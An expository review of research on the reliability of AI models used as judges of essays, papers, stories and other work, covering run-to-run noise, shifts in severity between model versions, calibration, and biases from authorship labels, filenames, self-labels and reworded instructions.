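The judge looks much more certain at temperature zero, but the story and the judge's starting probabilities are the same in every row. If the story deserves a 4, the judge at temperature zero is wrong every time. The marks can vary more when a judge explains its reasons first, since a different opening sentence can lead to a different conclusion.

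Temperature zero also discards information, because it gives the same 7 whether the judge's probability for that mark was 60 or 99 percent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) instead averaged the possible marks, weighting each by its probability. In the example, this gives 6.8 on every run. In tests on chatbot answers, these averages usually matched people's or GPT-4's preferences at least as well as ordinary marks did, but the method failed for a judge that didn't follow the prompt.

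Some variation remains at temperature zero. Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. Some models also use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, and the choice can depend on the other requests being processed at the same time. A tiny difference can change the verdict when two verdicts are almost equally probable.

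Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often AI judges change their verdicts when they repeat a comparison. Four judges made each comparison of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero, with the model version held constant. On one set of 5,000 comparisons, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts 0.13 percent of the time. The rate was 3.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that rounding, sub-network choice and hardware differences cause the changes, but did not test these explanations. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud service could sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again.

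The model itself can also change. Customers often request a model by a general name, and the company can replace the model behind that name without telling them. Lowering the temperature doesn't prevent this, and repeating the runs on the same afternoon won't reveal it.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separated these sources of variation on a large scale. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting data. Twelve AI judges marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays by American school students. Each judge marked every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, without writing out reasons first. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

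ENEM essays receive up to 200 points for each of five skills, or up to 1,000 in total. The variance in the total scores breaks down as follows.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge's severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's particular response to a topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge's particular response to an essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
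| Run-to-run noise | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Run-to-run noise is less than a tenth of the total, but it isn't negligible for a single student. Its standard deviation is about 43 points, so two runs by the same judge would typically differ by around 50 points.

Averaging runs by one judge can remove only the variance in that last row. If any of the twelve judges would have been an acceptable choice, differences between essays and topics account for 60 percent of the variance in a single mark. An unlimited number of runs by one judge would raise this to 65 percent, while one run from each of three judges would raise it to 82 percent. Kishore's simulated judges showed the same pattern. These percentages describe agreement among AI judges, which may all share some errors.

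Sunkavalli counted how many runs each judge needed to reach a dependability of 0.80. Dependability is the variance between essays divided by the sum of that variance and the judge's run-to-run variance. Nine judges needed one run, and the three Amazon Nova models needed two. The target is not very demanding, because with an essay variance of 13,716, a judge could reach it in one run even if its marks for the same essay had a standard deviation of 59 points.

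Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting. When eleven of the judges re-marked 125 essays at temperature zero, each judge's run-to-run variance fell by between 38 and 100 percent, and one judge gave every essay the same mark each time. But no judge's average mark moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so the harsh judges were still harsh.

### Similar correlations, very different marks

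The judges differed far more in severity than in how well they ranked the essays.

| Judge | Average gap from human marks | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 1 |
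| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 1 |

The most lenient and most severe judges are 219 points apart, though all the correlations fall between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of 0.53, but Llama would give an average essay 149 more points than Claude would. Weighted kappa doesn't isolate this difference in severity either, because it mixes severity with ranking.

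The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody has documented who the markers were or how many marked each essay. The gap of −189 therefore doesn't prove that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too harsh. The 219-point spread is more trustworthy because it depends only on the AI judges' marks.

The English essays allow a better comparison, since two trained people marked each of them. In every set of essays, the two people's average marks differed by 1 percent of the scale or less, while the eleven AI judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. A group of eleven tends to span a wider range than a group of two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the AI judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained markers'.

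Sunkavalli predicted that the AI judges would be as accurate as a second trained marker. The next table compares their errors, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap between marks. The scales differ from set to set, so errors can be compared only within a row.

| English essay set | Best AI judge's error | Second trained marker's error |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
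| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best of the eleven AI judges did worse than the human marker on three of the four sets, even though picking the best judge after seeing the results favors the AI side. The AI judges came closer to human performance at ranking. The best judge's correlation with one trained marker ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across the sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other trained marker, though on set 8 the AI judge correlated more strongly. The modest correlations on the Brazilian essays may therefore partly reflect noise in the human marks.

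### New versions of the same judge

The panel included five pairs of successive models, and severity changed in all five. Marks rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. They fell by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick, and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Knowing that a company's last update had made its judge more lenient would not have helped predict the effect of the next update.

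A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen marks drop by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. It could not have detected the drop from the correlation with human marks, which rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Weighted kappa fell by about 0.11 in this pair and clearly changed in four of the five model pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay level too.

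These were announced releases. To detect unannounced updates, Sunkavalli had each judge re-mark the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of data collection. The checks found no unannounced change in any judge's marks. They also showed that the provider had cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through, so that judge has no English results. All twelve judges ran on one cloud platform, so a shift between versions could come partly from changes in how the platform runs the models.

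### What calibration repaired

Calibration adjusts an AI judge's marks using human marks for a sample of the same essays. Sunkavalli tested it after seeing the main results, so this part of the study is exploratory. The simplest method subtracts the judge's average from the human average and adds the difference to every mark. Across the twelve judges, the average error on new essays was 191 points without calibration. It fell to 167 with 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

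A method that also stretches or shrinks the judge's scale reduced the error to 154 with 100 essays, though the difference from 160 could be chance. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of marks, did worse at 178, probably because 100 essays were too few to fit it. Most of the original error remained under every method, because it came from disagreement about particular essays rather than about the general level of the marks.

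The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56 percent of all essays when the human marks would have passed them. Calibrating on 100 essays cut this to 10 percent, but Nova Lite now passed another 16 percent that the human marks would have failed, so it still disagreed with the human marks on about a quarter of the decisions.

A single correction for all essays may also be too crude. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Some of this is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that were marked generously by chance, and any independent judge would tend to mark those lower. Sunkavalli checked this on the English essays by sorting them by one trained marker's marks and comparing the judges' marks with the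 other marker's. The judges still compressed the scale on two sets, but showed no clear pattern on the third and stretched it on the fourth. A teacher therefore can't assume that a correction fair to average writers will be fair to the best ones.

Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced the false drop of 133 points between versions to almost nothing, with a typical error of about 7 points. Detecting a change takes less work because it needs no human marks. Having the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus models took about 100 essays.

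A judge's overall impression of an essay can influence its separate marks for grammar, argument and other skills, which psychometricians call a halo effect. Repetition can't fix this either, but asking about each skill in a separate request roughly halved the effect for six of the cheaper judges. It is unclear whether AI judges show a stronger halo effect than trained people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but a later check on the same essays suggested that they don't.

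### Three runs over 11,513 papers

Sunkavalli's judges mostly agreed with themselves, but an October 2026 study of research papers found much less consistency. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score 11,513 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 1 to 10, using only their titles and abstracts. Over three runs at a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation between the rankings from any two runs was only 0.363. The ICC for a single run was 0.417, not far above the 0.327 that Huang and Zhou calculated for agreement between human reviewers at the same conference.

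Yet the three marks for each paper differed little, with a standard deviation that averaged 0.227 points. If the marks were whole numbers, at least half of the papers must have received the same mark all three times. The rankings were unstable because the judge gave almost every paper one of a few high marks. Fewer than 2 percent of papers averaged below 7, so a one-point change could move a paper past thousands of others.

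Huang and Zhou tested averaging on a smaller sample of 230 papers, chosen to cover the whole range of human scores. They first counted a score of 6 or more as a vote to accept, then tried a second cutoff that made the judge reject about the same share of papers as the human reviewers did.

| | 1 run | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 4 | Average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.396 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.446 | 0.482 |
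| Kappa, cutoff at 6 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Kappa, adjusted cutoff | 0.288 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.296 |

Averaging runs improved the ranking, raising its correlation from 0.396 to 0.482. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that rise implies a reliability of about 0.59 for one run in this sample, so averaging even unlimited runs would raise the correlation only to about 0.51. These estimates are rough because the sample has so few papers.

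Averaging did not improve the decisions to accept or reject, because almost every paper scored above 6 however many runs were averaged. The AI judge gave a 7 to one submission that all three reviewers had given a 1. Moving the cutoff helped far more than extra runs did, although it requires knowing roughly how many papers should fail. It helped less on a realistic pool, the 8,655 submissions that authors had not withdrawn, where it raised kappa from 0.004 to only 0.112. Rejecting every paper in that pool would still have been correct more often, because reviewers had scored 59.5 percent of them below 6.

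### Steady averages and unsteady papers

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, gave 984 papers on language technology to four models that anyone can download and run. Each model reviewed every paper three times under each of five prompts, at a temperature of 1. From run to run, a model's overall error and its correlation with human reviews varied by only about 0.02. But the three scores a model gave a paper under the same prompt were not all the same in 40.5 percent of cases, and in 22.1 percent they were more than half a point apart on a five-point scale.

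Noise would produce both results, since it largely cancels out over 984 papers but not over one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a test of chatbot answers, where an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about a point but changed 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed verdicts between runs but ranked the same five of the ten chatbots highest every time. Someone comparing two large groups of works can therefore tolerate noise that would be unacceptable to the author of a single work.

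The four models differed greatly in consistency.

| Judge | Papers whose three scores differed | Correlation with the closest human review | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 0.180 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 0.240 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 0.239 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 69% | 0.281 | 0.74 |

The most consistent of the four models had the lowest correlation with human reviews and the largest error, so choosing a judge by consistency would have selected the worst match for the human reviewers. The least consistent model had the highest correlation. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the correlations are inflated because Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with whichever human score was nearest. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have produced an average error of 0.68, and none of the four models did better.

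Noise in an AI's scores can also be mistaken for improvement. Hatzel and colleagues had Qwen3.6 35B review papers, make cosmetic edits in response and review them again, for ten rounds. Scores rose for 36 percent of the papers and fell for 22 percent. When they repeated the reviews without edits, the final score was higher than the first for 27 percent and lower for 28 percent. An author whose score rose after the edits would therefore have had little reason to credit the edits.

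Girrbach and colleagues had twelve models rate the same chatbot answers ten times at a temperature of 0.7. They measured consistency by how often a model gave its most common mark. The most consistent did so 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50 percent.

When the verdict is a choice between two works, the usual remedy is a majority vote. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it took 11 votes on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. Close choices need far more votes. A judge that picks story A on 75 percent of runs needs 9 votes for a 95 percent chance of an A majority, but one that picks it on 55 percent needs about 270. That many runs may not be worthwhile, since the judge barely prefers either story. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also found that judges often named a winner when the average marks they gave the two answers were nearly the same.

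### Stories, poems and newer models

Repeated runs on fiction have given both very high and very low agreement. In *POLARIS* (2026), a study of training small models to write long stories, GPT-5.4 scored 20 stories three times each. The ICC for a single run was 0.973 on the main measure of story quality, and noise made up only 2.6 percent of the variance. *POLARIS* attributes the rest to real differences in quality, but the repeated runs show only that GPT-5.4 scored the stories consistently. If it had a fixed preference for longer stories, the resulting differences in score would also be included in the remaining 97 percent.

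*Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories* (2025) compared six AI systems across separate sessions. Google's NotebookLM gave exactly the same results each time. Rankings from different sessions correlated 0.83 for Grok 3 but only 0.10 for Gemini 2.5. NotebookLM runs on Gemini models, so its difference from Gemini 2.5 may be due more to how the two products are set up than to literary judgment.

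*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o judge the same 15 poems ten times at a temperature of 1. The marks varied, but the ICCs were very high. However, these ICCs are for the average of ten runs, so they overstate the reliability of a single run, just as a large panel's alpha overstates the reliability of a single judge.

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025, revised August 2026), Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues studied judgments of counseling instead of literature, using some of the newest models tested with repeated runs. In June and July 2026, they had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each score 18 simulated counseling sessions three times on five qualities. Fifteen counseling experts also scored the sessions. The ICC for a single run ranged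 from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the quality.

All four models rated the sessions' overall quality well above the experts' average, by between 1.17 and 1.93 points on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave six of the sessions a 5 on all three runs, so its scores were perfectly repeatable but did not distinguish between those sessions. The experts gave the same six an average of 3.25. The experts are an imperfect standard, since the ICC for one expert was at most 0.26, but each session's average came from eight to ten of them, so a gap of more than a point is hard to dismiss as noise.

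### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Judge | Temperature | Works | Agreement between single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *POLARIS* | GPT-5.4 | not given | 20 stories | ICC 0.973 |
| Sunkavalli | 12 models | 0.7 | 977 Brazilian essays | dependability 0.80 or more for 9 judges |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | 4 models | provider's default | 18 counseling sessions | ICC 0.33 to 0.96 |
| Huang and Zhou | GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 11,513 paper abstracts | ICC 0.417 |

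Temperature can't explain this pattern, because Huang and Zhou used a lower temperature than Sunkavalli and found less agreement. How much scores differ between works matters more. In *POLARIS*, three runs on the same story had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, and scores across stories must have had a standard deviation of around 50 to give an ICC of 0.973. If a magazine used the same judge, with the same noise, on stories whose scores had a standard deviation of only 10, the ICC would be about 0.59. For this reason, Zhu recommends also reporting the coefficient that an error-free judge would get on the same works.

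The marks can be close together because the works are alike or because the judge doesn't distinguish them, and a low ICC doesn't show which. Conference submissions are probably more alike than a mixture of good and bad stories, but GPT-4o-mini also gave high marks to papers that reviewers thought very poor. Comparing the spread of the judge's marks with the spread of human marks helps to tell the two explanations apart. In Huang and Zhou's evenly spread sample, the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.16 and the AI judge's scores 0.74.

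The scoring scale also matters. In *Review Arcade*, one prompt allowed half points and another asked for whole points. With half points, Llama 3.3 70B gave 21 percent of the papers different scores when it judged them again, but the scores never differed by more than half a point. With whole points, only 11 percent of the papers got different scores, but every difference was at least a whole point. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the scale may not be the only cause. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) counts a judge as exactly consistent only when three marks out of 100 are identical, so a judge that gives 81, 82 and 81 does not qualify.

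Some of the difference comes from the model. Ayyagari found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about 40 times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 when both judged the same works with the same prompt and temperature. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Haiku rated chatbot answers for signs of bad behavior and gave 94 percent of them the same score on three runs at temperature zero. Raising the temperature to 0.3 made little difference. But Haiku's agreement with a second AI judge on the same task was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627.

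A newer version of a model is not always more consistent. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdicts less often than Sonnet 4.5 when comparing two answers directly. But when the models scored answers one at a time, the higher-scoring answer changed between runs in 14.7 percent of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and 12.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

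## What happens when the presentation changes but the work does not

Rerunning an identical request measures an AI judge's noise. To test framing invariance, researchers also keep the work fixed, change something around it, and measure how far the verdict moves. They might change the author's name, the filename, the wording of the instructions or the order in which the judge reads two stories.

### Random flips and steady pushes

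Some verdicts would change even if the presentation stayed the same, so these experiments need a rerun with nothing changed for comparison. If a judge changes 10 percent of its verdicts on that rerun and 12 percent after a change of typeface, the typeface had very little effect.

The direction of the changes also matters. The judge in the earlier example compared 100 pairs of stories in both orders and reversed its verdict on 30. On each of those 30 pairs, it chose either whichever story came first both times or whichever came second both times. If it favored the first position on 15 pairs and the second on the other 15, it picked the first story in exactly half of the 200 comparisons, and the reversals look like noise. If it favored the first position on 25 pairs and the second on 5, it picked the first story in 60 percent of the comparisons, which suggests a consistent bias toward the story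 it reads first.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't remove a judge's preference for a position, but running every pair in both orders stops that preference from favoring either story. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this preference as one of the most extensively studied biases in AI judges. Experiments on other biases have to shuffle the order too, because otherwise researchers may mistake the effect of position for the bias they are studying.

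### Queneau under false labels

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same trivial story 99 times. A man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger and later gets advice from a friend about his clothes. Each version is in a different style, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney dialect.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they had GPT-4 write a rival version from Queneau's plain opening version and a brief instruction for the style. Human and AI judges then read both versions of an exercise, in random order, and chose the one that better matched the style.

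Some judges saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and a third group saw the same labels swapped. Each of the 556 people judged five pairs under only one condition, so they had no chance to notice the swap. Thirteen models, the newest from 2025, judged the same pairs three times each at a temperature of 0.7.

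| Share choosing the AI version | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift from true to reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Reversing the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models shifted toward the passage labeled human, and even the least affected, Llama 4 Maverick, shifted more than people did. People evidently noticed the labels, because they took about 90 seconds to decide with them and 116 seconds without. But a person can still skim past a label, which may explain some of the gap between people and models. Labels always appeared on both passages or neither, so the experiment can't separate a penalty for the AI label from a bonus for the human one.

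The original labels also contrasted a famous author with a piece of software. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The shift was about as large as before in both tests. It was also similar with the neutral labels at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain it.

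In the second study, 14 models each wrote their own version of all 30 exercises, and each model judged all 420 versions against Queneau's. The effect therefore can't depend on something peculiar to GPT-4's writing, but it could still depend on something peculiar to Queneau's, because his book supplied every human passage.

The second study also lets us roughly separate random changes from the effect of the labels. When the labels switched, the models changed their choice in 32.5 percent of cases. Random changes would have split evenly between the two directions, but the net movement toward the AI version, now labeled human, was 25.8 points. About 29 percent of choices must therefore have moved toward that version and only about 3 percent away from it.

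The models gave a short reason after each choice, and the reasons changed sides too. With true labels, GPT-4o mini praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney exercise as vibrant and lively. With reversed labels, it called the same passage "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow". In 96 percent of the cases where a model changed its choice, at least one of its arguments changed sides. Arguments about clarity did so least often, in 9 percent of the cases where the model used them both times, compared with about 30 percent for arguments about vocabulary or rules. Because the models wrote these reasons after choosing, the reasons don't show what caused the choice. But a writer who received only the explanation might not realize that the choice depended on a label.

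Haverals and Martin suggest that models pick up the bias from human writing about AI and from training that rewards agreement with human preferences. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

### What the even split implies

Without labels, the 13 models chose GPT-4's version 49.4 percent of the time, which is close to chance. They may have been unable to tell which version was better, in which case the labels only affected choices where they had no preference, or they may have had firm preferences that canceled out across exercises. They did have a firm preference in at least one exercise, science fiction, where they chose GPT-4's version on 30 of 38 unlabeled runs (79 percent). Labels still changed that share, which fell to 46 percent under true labels and rose to 85 percent under reversed ones.

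The 34-point shift also depends on the even split, and would probably be smaller for less evenly matched pairs. Suppose labels multiply the odds of choosing a passage by a fixed factor. The odds of choosing GPT-4's version were 4.21 times as high under reversed labels as under true ones, so reversed labels multiply the unlabeled odds by about √4.21, or 2.05, and true labels divide them by the same amount. For an evenly matched pair, the share choosing GPT-4's version is then 33 percent under true labels and 67 percent under reversed ones, a shift of 34 points. If a judge prefers one passage 95 percent of the time without labels, the odds are 19 to 1, and the same factor moves that passage's share only between 90 and 97.5 percent, a shift of about 7 points.

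The real effect was less regular than this, and the Cockney exercise moved by 67 points. But the calculation suggests that labels affect close contests much more than lopsided ones. An AI-written sonnet with a human name on it probably wouldn't beat a far better sonnet, but it could well beat one of similar quality.

### The same story by a human, an AI or both

Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, tested judgments of literary quality more directly than a style-matching task does. They had ChatGPT write three children's stories in Italian in the manner of Roald Dahl. Four older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B) then filled in a questionnaire about each story. Each story was labelled in the instructions as the work of a human, an AI or a collaboration between the two. Each model answered 100 times for each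 combination of story and label, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires.

| Average rating | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1–7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1–7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Boring (1–7) | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Could win a literary prize (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

The models rated the stories as less beautiful, less exciting and more boring when they were labeled as written by AI. Adding a human collaborator to the label removed most of the difference in the ratings for beauty and excitement, but only about half of it on the questions about boredom, prizes and schools. The labels had little effect on answers to yes-or-no questions about the content, such as whether the story contained violence. Rospocher and colleagues think this is because such questions are more objective. The study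 used only three stories, all in one genre, and asking the same model about the same story 100 times doesn't make up for that.

### A name in the filename

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, and *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested much newer ones with a subtler label. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing quality of four texts that Popov had written without AI. The filename was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored each combination of text and filename 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10.

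The average effects were small. Compared with the plain and "Sergey" filenames, an AI's name in the filename lowered the marks by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised them by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These differences can't be compared directly with Haverals and Martin's 34 percentage points, because even a tenth of a point could decide between two stories that would otherwise get almost the same mark. A filename is also a weaker hint than an explicit statement of authorship.

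The averages also hid larger shifts on individual texts. Overall, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored files labeled "Claude" 0.10 points lower than files labeled with a rival's name. The gap was −0.56 for a book chapter, −0.49 for an article on chess, −0.09 for a teaching assignment and +0.75 for an exam answer. With 152 runs of each combination, noise can't explain such gaps. The label's effect is consistent for each text but differs in direction between texts, so the effects nearly cancel in the average. A judge can therefore pass an invariance test on average even if the label changes every author's score.

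Popov repeated the test on 90 texts that the three companies' models had written. This time all three judges gave slightly lower marks, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, when the filename named an AI instead of a person. About 63 percent of the variation due to labels was the same for every text with the OpenAI and Google models, but only 18 percent was with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In a small side test, how the judge received the exam answer affected the score more than the label did. When the prompt, sent through an outside service, contained both the filename and the text, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an average of 3.56 without a label and 4.25 with Claude's name. When Popov pasted the same text into Anthropic's own software, the averages were 5.57 and 5.58. When Popov uploaded it as a file, they were 4.77 and 4.49. The label's effect ranged from a drop of 0.28 points to a gain of 0.69, while switching from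 the outside service to pasting the text into Anthropic's software raised the unlabeled average by 2 points.

Removing names from files is easy, but the writing style may still identify the author. Without labels, Gemini 4 Argon scored texts by Google's model 0.55 points higher than their general quality and its own severity would predict. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored texts by Anthropic's model 0.28 points lower than predicted.

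### Whose work the judge thinks it is

None of these experiments has a user say "I wrote this", although that must be a common way to ask a chatbot about a story. A model that tends to please its users might then give the story a higher mark. The nearest evidence comes from Chae and colleagues, who told AI judges that a piece of work was the judge's own.

Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 prewritten sentences about events, characters, settings and style. No model wrote the story itself, so no judge could recognize its own prose. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. They rated them first without labels and later with the label "your own selection" or "another language model", which was false in half of the cases.

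On average, the models rated a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as someone else's. Whether it really was their own made no detectable difference. The models rated each selection separately, so the unlabeled ratings could serve as a baseline. Relative to that baseline, six of the ten models raised their ratings for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised their ratings, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

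Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect for research proposals. On a ten-point scale, proposals with the "own" label scored 0.20 points higher overall and 0.24 higher for novelty, but 0.12 lower for feasibility. So the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous. A user's claim of authorship may not have a similar effect, because a judge might favor its own work without flattering anyone else.

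### Rewording the instructions

The instructions to the judge are part of the presentation too. Choi and colleagues, whose threshold for reliability Zhu disputed, also tested whether trivial edits to the instructions change judges' scores. They misspelled five words, added three line breaks or replaced five words with synonyms, then had seven models from 2024 and 2025, run at temperature zero, score summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images.

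They analyzed the marks with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. It assumes that each work has a hidden quality θ, and that the chance of its getting a mark of at least k is

P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(θ − β<sub>k</sub>)</sup>)

Here β<sub>k</sub> is the quality at which a work has an even chance of getting a mark of at least k, and α is how sharply that chance rises with quality. Each wording of the instructions has its own α and β<sub>k</sub>, but a work's quality, θ, is the same under all of them. For each wording, Choi and colleagues calculated how much θ varies among works with the same mark. They divided the standard deviation of this figure across wordings by its average, and accepted a result of up to 0.10.

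No judge met that standard on every criterion. GPT-4o scored 0.06 when judging the fluency of summaries but 0.29 when judging their coherence. More detailed instructions often helped. They reduced GPT-4o's score on the naturalness of conversations from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the model to reason step by step reduced the score further, to 0.01. But the same request raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.21 to 0.47.

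This measure detects changes in how a judge groups works but can miss a change in severity, which matters to anyone using a pass mark. If a misspelling made a judge mark every work exactly one point lower, the measure would be zero, because the same works would still share a mark.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rewording an AI judge's instructions with that of a plain rerun. *PRISM* tests peer reviewers by having the judge score their reviews of research papers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored reviews by humans and five automated systems under the original instructions, a paraphrase and a version without examples. The table shows how closely each new ranking of the six reviewers matched the original, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Six reviewers form 15 pairs, so each pair that changes places lowers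 tau by 0.133.

| Quality of the review | Paraphrase | No examples | Plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws found | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Minor flaws found | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Constructiveness | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Handling of novelty | 0.20 | 0.73 | −0.20 |
| Depth of analysis | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Putting major flaws first | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

The paraphrase disrupted the ranking for novelty, but the plain rerun in the last column disrupted it even more, so the ranking was already unstable. The reruns covered only 30 papers, and some of the reviewers were nearly tied.

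Depth of analysis shows the opposite danger, a consistent shift in scores that someone looking only at rankings would miss. Measured by tau, removing the examples changed the rankings no more than a rerun did. But it raised every reviewer's depth score, by 0.05 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the best and worst reviewers were only 0.15 apart on the full set of papers.

### Which changes should not matter

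Few people would defend an AI judge whose verdict depends on a typo in its instructions. A verdict that depends on who wrote the work is easier to defend, because critics and philosophers have long disagreed about whether authorship bears on a work's value.

The critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. They held that a poem should be judged by what is in it, and that it belongs to the public once it is published. They still saw a role for history, since a reader has to know what the words meant when the poet used them. The French critic Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He argued that a text is made up of other texts and that its unity lies in the reader, so naming an author only limits what it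 can mean.

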